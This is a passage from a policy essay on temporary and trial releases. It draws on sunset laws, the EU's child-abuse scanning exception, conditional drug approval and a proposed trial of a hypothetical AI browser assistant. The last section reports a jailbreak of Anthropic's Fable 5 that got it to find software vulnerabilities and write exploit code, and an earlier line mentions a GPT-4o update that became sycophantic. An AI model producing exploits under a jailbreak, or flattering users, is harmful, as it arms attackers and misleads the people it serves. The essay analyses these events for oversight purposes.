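The assault weapons ban had a different weakness. It expired before there was enough evidence to judge its effects. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons, and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, for ten years, and ordered a study of the effects. But owners could keep or resell what they already had, so millions of large magazines stayed in circulation. When the criminologist Christopher Koper updated the evaluation in 2004, he thought it was still too early to judge firmly whether the ban had reduced gun crime. Congress let the ban lapse that September.

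Texas has a more systematic arrangement. Under a 1977 law, most state agencies shut down on a set date, usually every 12 years, unless the legislature renews them. A commission of legislators and members of the public, supported by a permanent staff, reviews each agency beforehand. The legislature has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more. It renews most agencies, usually with changes. By the early 1980s about three dozen states had sunset laws, but roughly a third of those later repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and ended few agencies.

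Legislators can also use an expiry date as a bargaining chip. Hardly anybody wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors, but in 2017 the legislature ended its session without renewing the state medical board, which licenses them, and the governor had to call a special session to keep the board from expiring.

### Europe's temporary exception

EU privacy law normally prevents messaging services from scanning private messages. In 2021 the EU made a temporary exception that let companies voluntarily look for images of child sexual abuse and for adults grooming children. According to DOT Europe's *Legal Opinion CSA Proposal* (2024), the exception was due to end on 3 August 2024, but the EU extended it to 3 April 2026 because it expected the permanent law to be late.

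The exception came with a duty to evaluate it, but the evaluators lacked the data they needed. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), the second evaluation, had much the same problems as the first. Companies supplied different kinds of information, many member states sent their figures late, and some sent none in time. The Commission did not adopt a standard reporting form until November 2024, more than three years after the exception began.

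Even the error rates for 2024 are not comparable. Google's was 0.54%, the share of automatically flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm. Meta's was 0.12%, but Meta counted items restored after an appeal, which leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed against. Yubo, a social app, reported 13%, based on automatic flags for grooming on which moderators took no action. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, has pointed to the report's statement that the "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the exception is proportionate (Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*).

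On 26 March 2026 the Parliament rejected another extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026), and the exception lapsed a week later. The member states' governments then sent the proposal back for a second reading, where the default is reversed and a text passes unless an absolute majority of all members (360 at the time) votes against it.

The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* records that in July, 314 members voted to reject the text and 276 voted against rejecting it. The text survived despite this majority, and EDRi, a digital rights group that opposes the scanning, complains in *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) that the procedure in effect counted absent members as supporters. More than 100 members were absent because the vote took place at the last session before the summer break.

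Opponents managed to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The renewed exception runs from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028, and the Commission still describes it as temporary, according to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026).

Most members who took a side opposed the text both times, so it was the change of default that let the exception return.

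### Reviews that can change the outcome

Texas pays people to review an agency before its sunset date. The EU asked companies and governments for evidence about a practice that many of them wanted to continue, and for most of the period it gave them no standard form. A company running a trial should therefore assign the analysts, reserve their time and test the data collection before the first user joins. If it waits until the end date is near, probably only the product team will have any figures.

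Reviewers also need something to compare the results with. The weapons ban applied to the whole country and the scanning exception to the whole EU, so researchers had to guess what would have happened without them. Experimental legislation avoids this problem, but governments are often reluctant to use it because it treats similar people differently. A software company can make the comparison much more easily, because it can compare a randomly chosen 1% of users in a trial with the other 99%. It loses that comparison group as it expands the trial, so the review has to happen before the expansion.

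The choice of date also matters. Section 215 came up for its last renewal in the same week that the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Nobody could have planned for that, but a company can avoid setting an end date near public holidays and major product launches. If the trial ends the day before the chief executive is due to present the feature at the company's annual conference, the review is unlikely to lead to a withdrawal.

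None of the five measures in the table had a limit on renewals, and legislators generally can't stop their successors from passing another extension. But without a limit, extending is the easiest choice in any doubtful case, because it offends few people and doesn't require anyone to judge whether the measure works. Enough extensions make a trial permanent without anyone having decided that it should be. A company can't bind itself completely either, but if it publishes a limit of one extension, a second would be an obvious breach.

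### Temporary permission for AI

Some governments now give AI companies permissions with end dates. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, sometimes with relief from particular rules. The EU's AI Act originally required every member state to have one by August 2026. The Act's clearest time limit is for tests of high-risk systems on members of the public outside a sandbox. These tests may last up to six months, and the company can extend them by up to six more if it explains why. Participants must normally consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These rules would also suit a trial release.

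Proposals in the US and UK are looser. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would offer companies two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for a total of ten years. Ten years is a long time in AI, so a waiver that long would be hard to distinguish from a change in the law. The following month, the British government proposed "AI Growth Labs", in which it would relax some rules temporarily and could make the changes permanent if the tests went well. Ranchordás has criticised sandboxes for weak methods. Participants are companies that chose to apply, so their results may not hold for others, and regulators often don't specify beforehand how they will judge success.

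In a pilot, Utah became the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). State and federal law do not strictly allow this. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Utah waived its requirements for the pilot and that the US Food and Drug Administration signalled it did not plan to intervene. The Utah law that allows such waivers has its own sunset clause, which the legislature has already extended.

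For the first company, Doctronic, doctors were to review the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system could renew prescriptions by itself, with doctors checking some of its decisions later.

By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error rule out only error rates above about 1.2%. Even after a perfect first stage, a system handling 10,000 renewals a month could still make 120 serious errors a month. The true rate may well be far lower, since the patient is already taking the drug and an earlier prescriber has approved it. Doctors also make mistakes, and some patients go without medicine while they wait for an appointment. But the first stage is too short to establish the true error rate or how it compares with these risks, so the later checks are at least as important. The state should compare their results with a sample of renewals by doctors.

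By July 2026, Utah's medical board wanted the pilot halted. In October the state had pilots with four companies, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Running several pilots could show whether one company's results hold for others. But Utah expanded the experiment less than a year after it began, despite the board's objections, and wider use will make the permission harder to end.

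### An end date for the browser assistant

In the hypothetical browser assistant example, the company should end its trial after 60 days, which covers the 45 days it may need to notice that a rare harm has doubled. The decision is due on day 50, which leaves ten days' notice before anything changes. All users should join in the first week so that the company can observe most of them for nearly the whole trial. The company may extend the trial once, by 30 days, but only to answer a question it has put in writing.

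If nobody has decided by day 50, the company announces that the riskier parts of the assistant will lapse on day 60. The table sets out what then happens to each feature, and to anything users have already set up, so that the assistant doesn't keep working under old permissions as US surveillance has.

| Feature | If nobody decides | What users already have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | The assistant stops storing and using personal details | Users can view, copy or delete their details for 30 days, after which the company deletes them |
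| Tool use | The assistant can only read pages and write drafts | Drafts stay where they are |
| Autonomy | The assistant asks before every purchase | Scheduled tasks pause until the user approves them |

The earlier worked example can be used to estimate roughly what an expiry default is worth. In that example, the trial was worth 9.1 if the company withdrew failed features half the time. Suppose that for 30% of failed features nobody gets round to deciding, and for 20% the company deliberately keeps the feature. With an expiry default, the undecided 30% would be withdrawn too, which raises the withdrawal rate to 80% and the value of the trial to 41.0.

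The drawback is that good features will sometimes lapse through neglect. If 5% of them do, the value of the trial falls by 4.2, to 36.8. On these numbers, the expiry default would be the worse choice only if more than about 38% of good features lapsed this way.

The 30% may be too generous. A popular feature has a product manager who will remember the date and ask for a renewal, and an expiry default won't stop a company that is determined to keep a bad feature. But it does require the product manager to present evidence to someone else, on a date the product team did not choose. If features continued by default, the safety staff would have to call for that review themselves.

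### Firms that build on a feature

Other businesses dislike end dates, often with good reason. As the EU's scanning exception neared its end, Freshfields' *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026) warned that technology companies were about to lose the legal basis for work they had done for years. Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* described similar uncertainty for the communications companies that must help with US surveillance. The research tax credit is perhaps the best example. Congress wanted companies to invest in long projects, but for more than 30 years companies could not be sure the credit would last as long as their projects. A travel agency that connected its booking system to the browser assistant would have to plan for the chance that the assistant might be unable to buy tickets on day 61.

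However, the agency would also face uncertainty without an end date, since typical beta terms let a company remove a feature whenever it likes. With an end date and published criteria, the agency at least knows when a change is likely and has some idea of what it will depend on. Part of the trouble with Section 702 was that Congress kept deciding at the last moment. The ten days' notice in the browser assistant's trial avoids the worst of that, although a business that has to rewrite software would reasonably want longer.

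Some firms will still refuse to build on the feature until the trial is over. This is mostly good, because it keeps the feature easy to withdraw, but the company will learn less from the trial about what other firms would do with it. The company could invite a few of these firms to take part, on condition that their products also work without the feature.

A feature that passes its review should lose its end date. Otherwise it could end up like the research tax credit, which Congress had to renew every few years even though few members wanted to abolish it.

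## Getting the promised evidence: lessons from conditional drug approval

An end date forces a decision, but somebody still has to gather the evidence for it. A company that promises at launch to keep studying its product has much less reason to finish the work once the product is selling. Drug regulators have struggled with this since 1992, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began approving some drugs on early evidence, on condition that their makers later supplied better evidence, known as confirmatory evidence.

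### How accelerated approval works

The American scheme, accelerated approval, covers drugs for serious conditions that lack a good treatment. Proving that a cancer drug prolongs life can take years, so the maker first shows that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that should predict a benefit but is not itself one. For cancer drugs this is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. FDA approves the drug if it considers the surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The maker must then complete a confirmatory trial, which normally measures the benefit directly, for instance by recording how long patients live. FDA converts the approval into a regular one if the trial succeeds, and may withdraw it if the trial fails.

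Conditional approval depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guide for drug makers, describes good and bad ones. Blood pressure is a reliable surrogate because many different drugs that lower it have also reduced strokes. Body temperature is a poor guide to whether a drug works against an infection, because a drug can bring down a fever without affecting the disease. Some surrogates have looked convincing and then failed, as when drugs that raised "good" cholesterol did not protect the heart as researchers had expected.

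A failed trial is one of four grounds for withdrawing approval. FDA can also do so if the maker does not pursue the trial with "due diligence", if other evidence casts doubt on the drug's safety or effectiveness, or if the maker advertises it misleadingly. Meanwhile, the label has to tell doctors that the benefit is uncertain.

The European Union's version, the conditional marketing authorisation, lasts one year at a time. The company has to apply for renewal six months before the year ends, and the European Medicines Agency then reviews the drug's benefits and risks and the progress of the studies the company must complete. A company that does not apply loses the authorisation. But if it applies on time, the authorisation stays valid until the European Commission decides, so automatic expiry does not protect patients when the regulator is slow.

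Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, shows how long it can take to end a conditional authorisation. The EU authorised it conditionally in 2014 and kept renewing it. In September 2023 the agency's experts recommended against another renewal, because a further trial had not confirmed the benefit. The company asked for a re-examination, the Commission sent the opinion back for more work, and the authorisation ended only in March 2025. However, EU regulators did have to reconsider the authorisation every year, which the American scheme does not require.

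### How often the evidence arrives

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) used public FDA data to follow 129 approvals from 2013 to 2023, counting each approved use of a drug separately. Of the 46 approvals that were more than five years old, only 20 (43%) had confirmatory trials showing that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. Trials for another 19 had shown neither benefit, and the remaining seven still had no results after a median of 6.3 years.

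FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval. At least nine of those 29 must therefore have had no proven effect on survival or quality of life. In a wider group of 48 conversions, FDA overlooked a negative trial only once. But in 21 cases it accepted a delay in the growth or spread of the cancer as sufficient benefit, and in seven it relied on tumour shrinkage, usually combined with how long the shrinkage lasted. The confirmatory trial therefore often measured another surrogate, or even the same one.

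FDA does this because delaying the disease may be valuable to a patient, and because survival is hard to interpret if patients switch to other drugs when their cancer returns. But an AI company that used ratings both to justify a trial and to confirm its result would have the same problem.

Later studies covered longer periods and other countries. The table shows what had happened to the approvals in each.

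| Study and group | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, US cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, US cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022 | 167 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Du and colleagues, US cancer approvals based on trials without a comparison group, to August 2025 | 161 | 44% | 14% | 42% |
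| Du and colleagues, the same in China | 105 | 24% | 2% | 74% |

*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) included very recent approvals, and China's scheme is young, so a large unresolved share is partly to be expected. It is more worrying that 18 of the 67 unresolved American approvals had passed the deadline for their trials.

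Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, examined why approvals ended. Of the 31 withdrawals, 12 followed a finding that the drug brought no benefit, ten were due to concerns about safety or effectiveness, and nine occurred because the confirmatory data never came. Withdrawals were partly predictable from early results, with odds 4.6 times as high for drugs whose first trial had shown a low benefit on a standard European scale.

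Drugs that eventually failed also left the market sooner if the confirmatory trial was already running at approval, after a median of 3.8 years rather than 7.3. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, found a similar gap among drugs that succeeded, which FDA converted to full approval after 2.8 years if the trial was under way at approval and 5.6 years if it was not. Some of this difference may arise because makers start trials sooner for drugs they believe in. The same paper found that trials showing a large benefit finished earlier, and recommends that doctors treat a late trial as a warning sign.

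Withdrawals seem to have become faster. Liu and colleagues report that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years over their study period, and Liu said in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that quicker withdrawals, where appropriate, are good for patients. Part of the fall is an artefact, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to leave the market by the time the study appeared in 2024. Over the same period, the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years.

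Early approval may still be worthwhile, because patients benefit from getting a good drug sooner. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated both for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. From 2012 to 2020, about 179,000 Medicare patients received cancer drugs during the early-access period. About 17% of them took a drug for a use that later lost its approval, and fewer than half took one that prolonged life. Early access still added about 76,000 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. Three approvals, for two immune therapies and a chemotherapy drug, accounted for 68% of the added years.

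Most of the value therefore came from a few successes that hardly anyone could have confidently identified at the start. This is a good argument for letting uncertain products in, but it does not justify keeping the failures, which added nothing to the 76,000 years.

Drug makers are more optimistic about the rest. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared patients in ordinary care and found better outcomes with most of the drugs studied than with existing treatments, though doctors may choose a new drug for patients who were likely to do better anyway. The researchers, several of whom work for the drug company Genentech, suggest that regulators may need to look beyond randomised trials for relatively rare conditions.

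### Avastin, Makena and Relyvrio

Genentech's drug Avastin was already on sale for other cancers when FDA granted it accelerated approval for breast cancer in February 2008. The one supporting study found that adding Avastin to chemotherapy delayed the worsening of the disease by a median of 5.5 months, but it did not show that patients lived longer or felt better. Two more trials were under way. Their results, which Genentech submitted in November 2009, showed a shorter delay than the first study, and FDA proposed to withdraw the approval.

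Genentech disputed the evidence on Avastin and how FDA should weigh the drug's risks. FDA's outside advisers had voted 12 to 1 to remove the breast cancer use from the label, and they voted 6 to 0 for removal after a two-day hearing in June 2011, according to R&D World. FDA withdrew the approval that November. Karst (2011), in *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*, noted that no earlier dispute of this kind had gone through a hearing to a decision. Doctors could still prescribe Avastin for breast cancer because it remained on sale for other diseases, and California Healthline's *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer* reported that Medicare would keep paying for that use.

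The dispute over Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, lasted longer. FDA approved it in February 2011. The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, failed in 2019, and FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 to withdraw the drug. FDA staff formally proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The maker, Covis, asked for a hearing, which was held two years later and ended in a 14 to 1 vote against the drug. Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey* reported that Covis then offered to take Makena off the market but wanted 21 weeks to wind down. FDA refused to wait and ended the approval on 6 April 2023, two and a half years after proposing it (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). Fortune (2023) called it the first time FDA had forced a conditionally approved drug off the market, since Avastin had lost only one of its uses.

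Covis argued that PROLONG had enrolled the wrong women and was too small to overturn the original study, according to BioSpace's *FDA Adcomm Votes 14-1 to Pull Covis' Makena from the Market*. The argument had some force, but the drug's approval had made the trial harder to run well. Few pregnant women will risk getting a placebo in a trial if their doctor can prescribe the drug, so most participants came from outside the United States. The maker was therefore defending continued sales by citing flaws that those sales had helped cause. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Makena Saga Shows How Hard It Is to Remove Unproven Drug* put total sales at about $1.5 billion and noted that Makena's presence on the market also deterred research into better treatments.

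Relyvrio was a treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells people need to move, swallow and breathe. Its maker, Amylyx, had one small study with missing data. FDA's advisers narrowly opposed approval in March 2022, and FDA called them back in September. *FDA panel backs much-debated ALS drug in rare, 2nd review* (Perrone, 2022) reports that a senior FDA official then asked the company's founders to commit publicly to withdrawing the drug if a 600-patient trial already under way failed. Justin Klee, one of the founders, agreed.

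The advisers voted 7 to 2 in favour. One who had changed her mind said the possibility of withdrawal left her "somewhat assured". Caleb Alexander, who voted against, thought FDA was badly underestimating how difficult a withdrawal would be. His doubt was reasonable, because FDA gave Relyvrio an ordinary approval and so could not have used the special procedures for withdrawing accelerated approvals if Amylyx had broken its promise.

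The trial failed in March 2024, and Amylyx took the drug off the market in April. The company gave up a product that had brought in more than $380 million the year before, according to *ALS Patients Lose Another Treatment Option*. The legal formalities took until August 2025, but by then they had little practical effect.

| | Avastin for breast cancer | Makena | Relyvrio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
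| Approved | February 2008 | February 2011 | September 2022 |
| Confirmatory trial failed | Results submitted November 2009 | 2019 | March 2024 |
| Left the market, or lost approval for this use | November 2011 | April 2023 | April 2024 |
| Time from failure to exit | 2 years | About 4 years | About 1 month |
| Maker's position | Opposed withdrawal | Opposed it until after the hearing | Had promised to withdraw |

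A single case cannot prove that promises work. Amylyx might have withdrawn Relyvrio anyway, because the trial gave a clear answer and a long fight could have damaged the company's standing with FDA, which would judge its next drug. Still, this was an unusually good promise. It specified one trial and one consequence, and a founder made it publicly while the company still needed something from FDA. Genentech and Covis faced a legal threat of withdrawal but had not agreed beforehand on what result would settle the matter.

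The promise also helped persuade advisers to accept evidence they had rejected six months earlier, so patients spent about a year and a half taking a drug that did not work. A credible plan for withdrawal can make people less careful about the release. The ALS Association, a patients' group, said that its members had knowingly accepted the risk that the drug would not work. They had very little time and few other treatments, unlike someone using an AI feature to book a flight.

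### The reform of 2022

In December 2022, while the Makena case was still unresolved, Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval. FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025) describes the changes as giving FDA's authority new "teeth".

FDA must now set conditions for the confirmatory trial by the day it approves the drug. These can include the trial's design, enrollment targets and a completion date. The maker reports on progress about every 180 days, and FDA publishes the information. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, points out that if the maker misses the conditions, FDA can treat that as a lack of due diligence and begin a withdrawal. Before the reform, it was much harder to show that a company was delaying on purpose.

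The FDA can also refuse approval until the trial is under way, and in the draft guide of December 2024 it said it would normally do so. It defined "under way" in another draft a month later. Targeted Oncology reported that the trial must have a target completion date, have made progress and have begun enrolling patients, so a signed contract with a research firm would not be enough.

Withdrawal itself became simpler. The company gets notice, an explanation, a meeting with the head of FDA or a deputy, and a written appeal. Whoever hears the appeal must not have helped propose the withdrawal or work under anyone who did, apart from the head of the agency. FDA also has to invite public comments and publish a response to them. It expects 30 days to be enough for the comments and the company's appeal. But the procedure sets no deadline for the final decision, so a determined company may still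 be able to delay it.

FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for a blood cancer, after the confirmatory trial suggested that patients taking it might die sooner. Staff proposed withdrawal in July 2023, the maker appealed, and FDA made its final decision in February 2024. This took seven months, much faster than the thirty for Makena. However, the maker had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021, so this was an easy test. Nobody yet knows how well the procedure would work for a popular drug that earns its maker hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

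The rule on starting trials early has had a more visible effect. In March 2024 the drug company Regeneron announced that FDA had declined to approve its lymphoma drug odronextamab, and that the only obstacle was enrolment in the confirmatory trials. People with lymphoma therefore had to wait for a drug that FDA might otherwise have approved. But FDA had more influence over the trials before approval than it would have had afterward.

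### Planning for changes

Even a well-run confirmatory trial depends on the product staying the same. A pill keeps the same ingredients after approval, but an AI feature may have a new model, instructions and safeguards within months. FDA has faced this problem with medical devices that contain AI, such as software used to find fractures on X-rays. The maker normally needs FDA's permission again before making a significant change, which would discourage it from retraining the software on better data.

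The 2022 law therefore also provided for predetermined change control plans. The maker submits a plan together with the device, and FDA reviews both. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without returning for permission. FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three things:

- A description of each planned change, specific enough for FDA to assess.
- A protocol covering the data, the retraining, the tests, the results an update has to achieve, and how it will reach users.
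- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and in combination.

If an update fails its tests, the maker must not release it. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application, and the device has to keep its original purpose. Under such a plan, the maker could update the fracture software to read images from another make of X-ray machine, but not to diagnose tumours.

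The demand to assess changes in combination would have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when several training changes that had each looked beneficial combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic. But these plans control updates and barely address when a device should leave the market.

For a trial release, the plan answers a question that otherwise ruins the evidence, namely which version the results apply to. Anthropic's changing browser extension had this problem. The company with the invented browser assistant could list in advance which changes it may make during its trial:

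| Change during the trial | Condition | Effect on the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix a security flaw or block a dangerous site | None, but record the date | Continues |
| Replace the model with a newer version | No more unrequested purchases than before on the same test tasks, and no more than 1% of newly written attacks succeed | Continues, with results also reported separately for each version |
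| Raise the spending limit, open banking sites or add scheduled purchases | Not allowed | Needs a new trial |

Each permitted change should reach the comparison group at the same time. Otherwise, the company might credit the feature with an improvement that came from the new model.

### How far the comparison holds

The biggest difference is that nobody requires an AI company to do any of this. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, demand a trial and make the drug illegal to sell. For most AI features, the company chooses the test, runs it, judges the result and collects the revenue. Even with an outside regulator and a legal duty, more than a quarter of the unresolved American approvals that Du and colleagues examined had overdue trials. There is little reason to expect AI companies to keep purely voluntary promises more reliably, unless they arrange beforehand for breaking them to be embarrassing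 or expensive.

AI features also lack an agreed measure of benefit. Cancer researchers argue about surrogates, but they all accept that living longer is good. The makers of a browser assistant might point to completed tasks, time saved, ratings or the number of people who return the next day. A company with dozens of figures can nearly always find one that has improved, so it should choose and publish one or two before the trial.

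In other respects, AI companies have an easier task than drug makers. They can see results every day and do not have to recruit patients through hospitals in several countries. They can also withdraw a feature within hours and have no leftover stock to deal with, whereas distributors still held Makena when its approval ended. The long delays in the drug cases came mostly from slow trials and legal procedure, so an AI company that took two years to withdraw a failed feature would not have the same excuses.

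This speed also weakens the case for relying on surrogates. FDA accepts them because people with cancer may die during the years it takes to measure survival. A company should be able to tell within a few weeks whether an assistant saves its users time without leaving them to sort out its mistakes, and people can book their own flights in the meantime. The company can therefore insist on evidence of real benefit before it releases the feature to everybody, and needs to postpone only the questions that take months to answer. Letting a competitor launch first has a commercial cost, sometimes a large one, but it is not comparable to a patient's need for treatment.

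### A confirmatory study for the browser assistant

Suppose the company is deciding whether to let the assistant buy things without asking. Its surrogate evidence, tests on dummy accounts and good ratings from staff, is enough to begin a small trial. The confirmatory study has to test whether people are better off when the assistant buys without asking than when the same assistant asks before each purchase.

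The company recruits 40,000 volunteers and randomly assigns half to the version that buys without asking and half to the version that asks. The first group supplies the trial's 100,000 sessions a day. Because both groups are volunteers, differences between volunteers and other users do not distort the comparison.

The two main outcomes are the time people spend on their purchases each week, including time spent cancelling orders and arguing with airlines, and the share of purchases that went wrong. A week after one randomly chosen purchase, the company asks each person whether it was what they wanted and whether they had to correct it. Reviewers outside the product team check disputed cases without knowing which group the person was in.

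The feature passes if it saves time and does not cause many more mistakes. Say that 2% of purchases go wrong when the assistant asks first, and that the company is willing to accept an increase of less than one percentage point. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the normal error rate (0.02) and d is the largest acceptable increase (0.01). The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a feature that is worse by the full percentage point to 2.5%, and the 1.28 gives a feature that causes no extra mistakes a 90% chance of passing. The answer is about 4,100 people per group, so the study works even if only a little over a fifth of the 20,000 in each group reply. A low response would still be a concern, since people with a bad experience may be more eager to answer, or may have given up on the assistant. Refund requests, which the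 company can count for everybody, offer a check.

Measuring the time saved requires fewer people. If weekly times vary with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, about 3,000 people per group give a 90% chance of detecting an average saving of five minutes a week. A much smaller saving would hardly justify letting software spend people's money unsupervised.

This fits into the 60-day trial because the last answers arrive by day 45, in time for the decision on day 50. Having the study ready before the first session corresponds to having a drug trial under way before approval. The company should publish weekly figures for recruitment and replies. The product team should not see the two main outcomes until the end, because it may be tempted to redefine what counts as a mistake if it sees a disappointing trend. Staff watching for serious harm still see everything they need, and the withdrawal criteria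 apply throughout.

Before the trial, the chief executive should promise, as specifically as Amylyx did, that the assistant will go back to asking before every purchase if the feature does not save time or the study cannot rule out the extra percentage point of mistakes. An unclear result counts as a failure unless the company uses its single 30-day extension to collect more answers.

Some questions will remain after day 50, such as whether people gradually stop checking their bank statements or lose track of their subscriptions. If the feature passes, the company can ask the comparison group to keep the older version for another four months, perhaps for a small payment, and then compare the two groups again. By then millions of people may be using the feature, and the company will be much like a drug maker with a popular product. It should therefore announce by day 50 when the second result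 is due, who will publish it, and what increase in unnoticed charges would make the assistant start asking again.

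## Deciding who may order a withdrawal

Amylyx kept its promise to withdraw Relyvrio, but Genentech and Covis fought to keep their drugs' approvals. A company running a trial must therefore decide who can withdraw a feature when the people selling it would rather keep it. Any of six parties could hold this reversal right.

| Holder | Speed | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
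| Product team | Minutes | Knows the feature best, but may measure only the harms it expected | Severe, since its success depends on the feature | To its managers |
| Safety officer | Minutes to hours | Good, with direct access to the logs | Moderate, as an employee who may own shares | To the chief executive or the board |
| Board | Days to weeks | Mostly what managers tell it | Considerable, since directors look after the company's value | To shareholders and courts |
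| Outside evaluator | Days, or hours if it works inside the company | Good on testing, limited by the access it gets | Depends on the company for access and sometimes for fees | Mostly to its own reputation |
| Regulator | Days to months | Mostly what companies report | Little financial interest, but a fear of blame | To courts and legislators, under published rules |
| Government | Hours | Secret intelligence, but little about the product | Political | To voters and courts, slowly |

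Here, "regulator" means an agency that applies rules published in advance, and "government" means ministers or senior officials using broader powers, such as those over national security.

The product team can be trusted to withdraw a feature when its fault embarrasses the company. OpenAI's staff, for example, began rolling back a sycophantic GPT-4o update within four days of its launch. The team is a poor choice when users like the fault, or when nobody outside the company can see it. A safety officer is better placed, but only if they can order a withdrawal without first asking the chief executive. The board is too slow to meet a four-hour deadline, but it can protect a safety officer from being fired for ordering a withdrawal.

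A company can also let any one of several people restrict a feature but only one person restore it. If each of three people with the power to restrict would act on a genuine fault 60% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. False alarms also become more likely. If each would wrongly restrict a good feature 5% of the time, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. In practice the three would read the same reports and talk to each other, so both figures are too high. The arrangement suits a mild restriction, such as making the feature ask before each purchase, much better than the removal of a whole model.

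### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government used such a power on two AI models in June 2026, although nobody had agreed beforehand that it had one. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence.

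A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on a voluntary scheme for developers to show powerful models to the government before release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had let officials test Fable 5, and that a person close to the company said the officials had approved its release. Then officials learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had found a jailbreak. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

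The two sides disagree about the calls that followed on Friday 12 June. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)). A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

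At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could access either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night and kept its older models online.

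Officials gave several reasons, which don't entirely match:

- Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models.
- An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.
- Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable, and that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched it.
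- The news outlet Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

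Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that if such findings were generally treated as grounds for a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. It later tested whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new, and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

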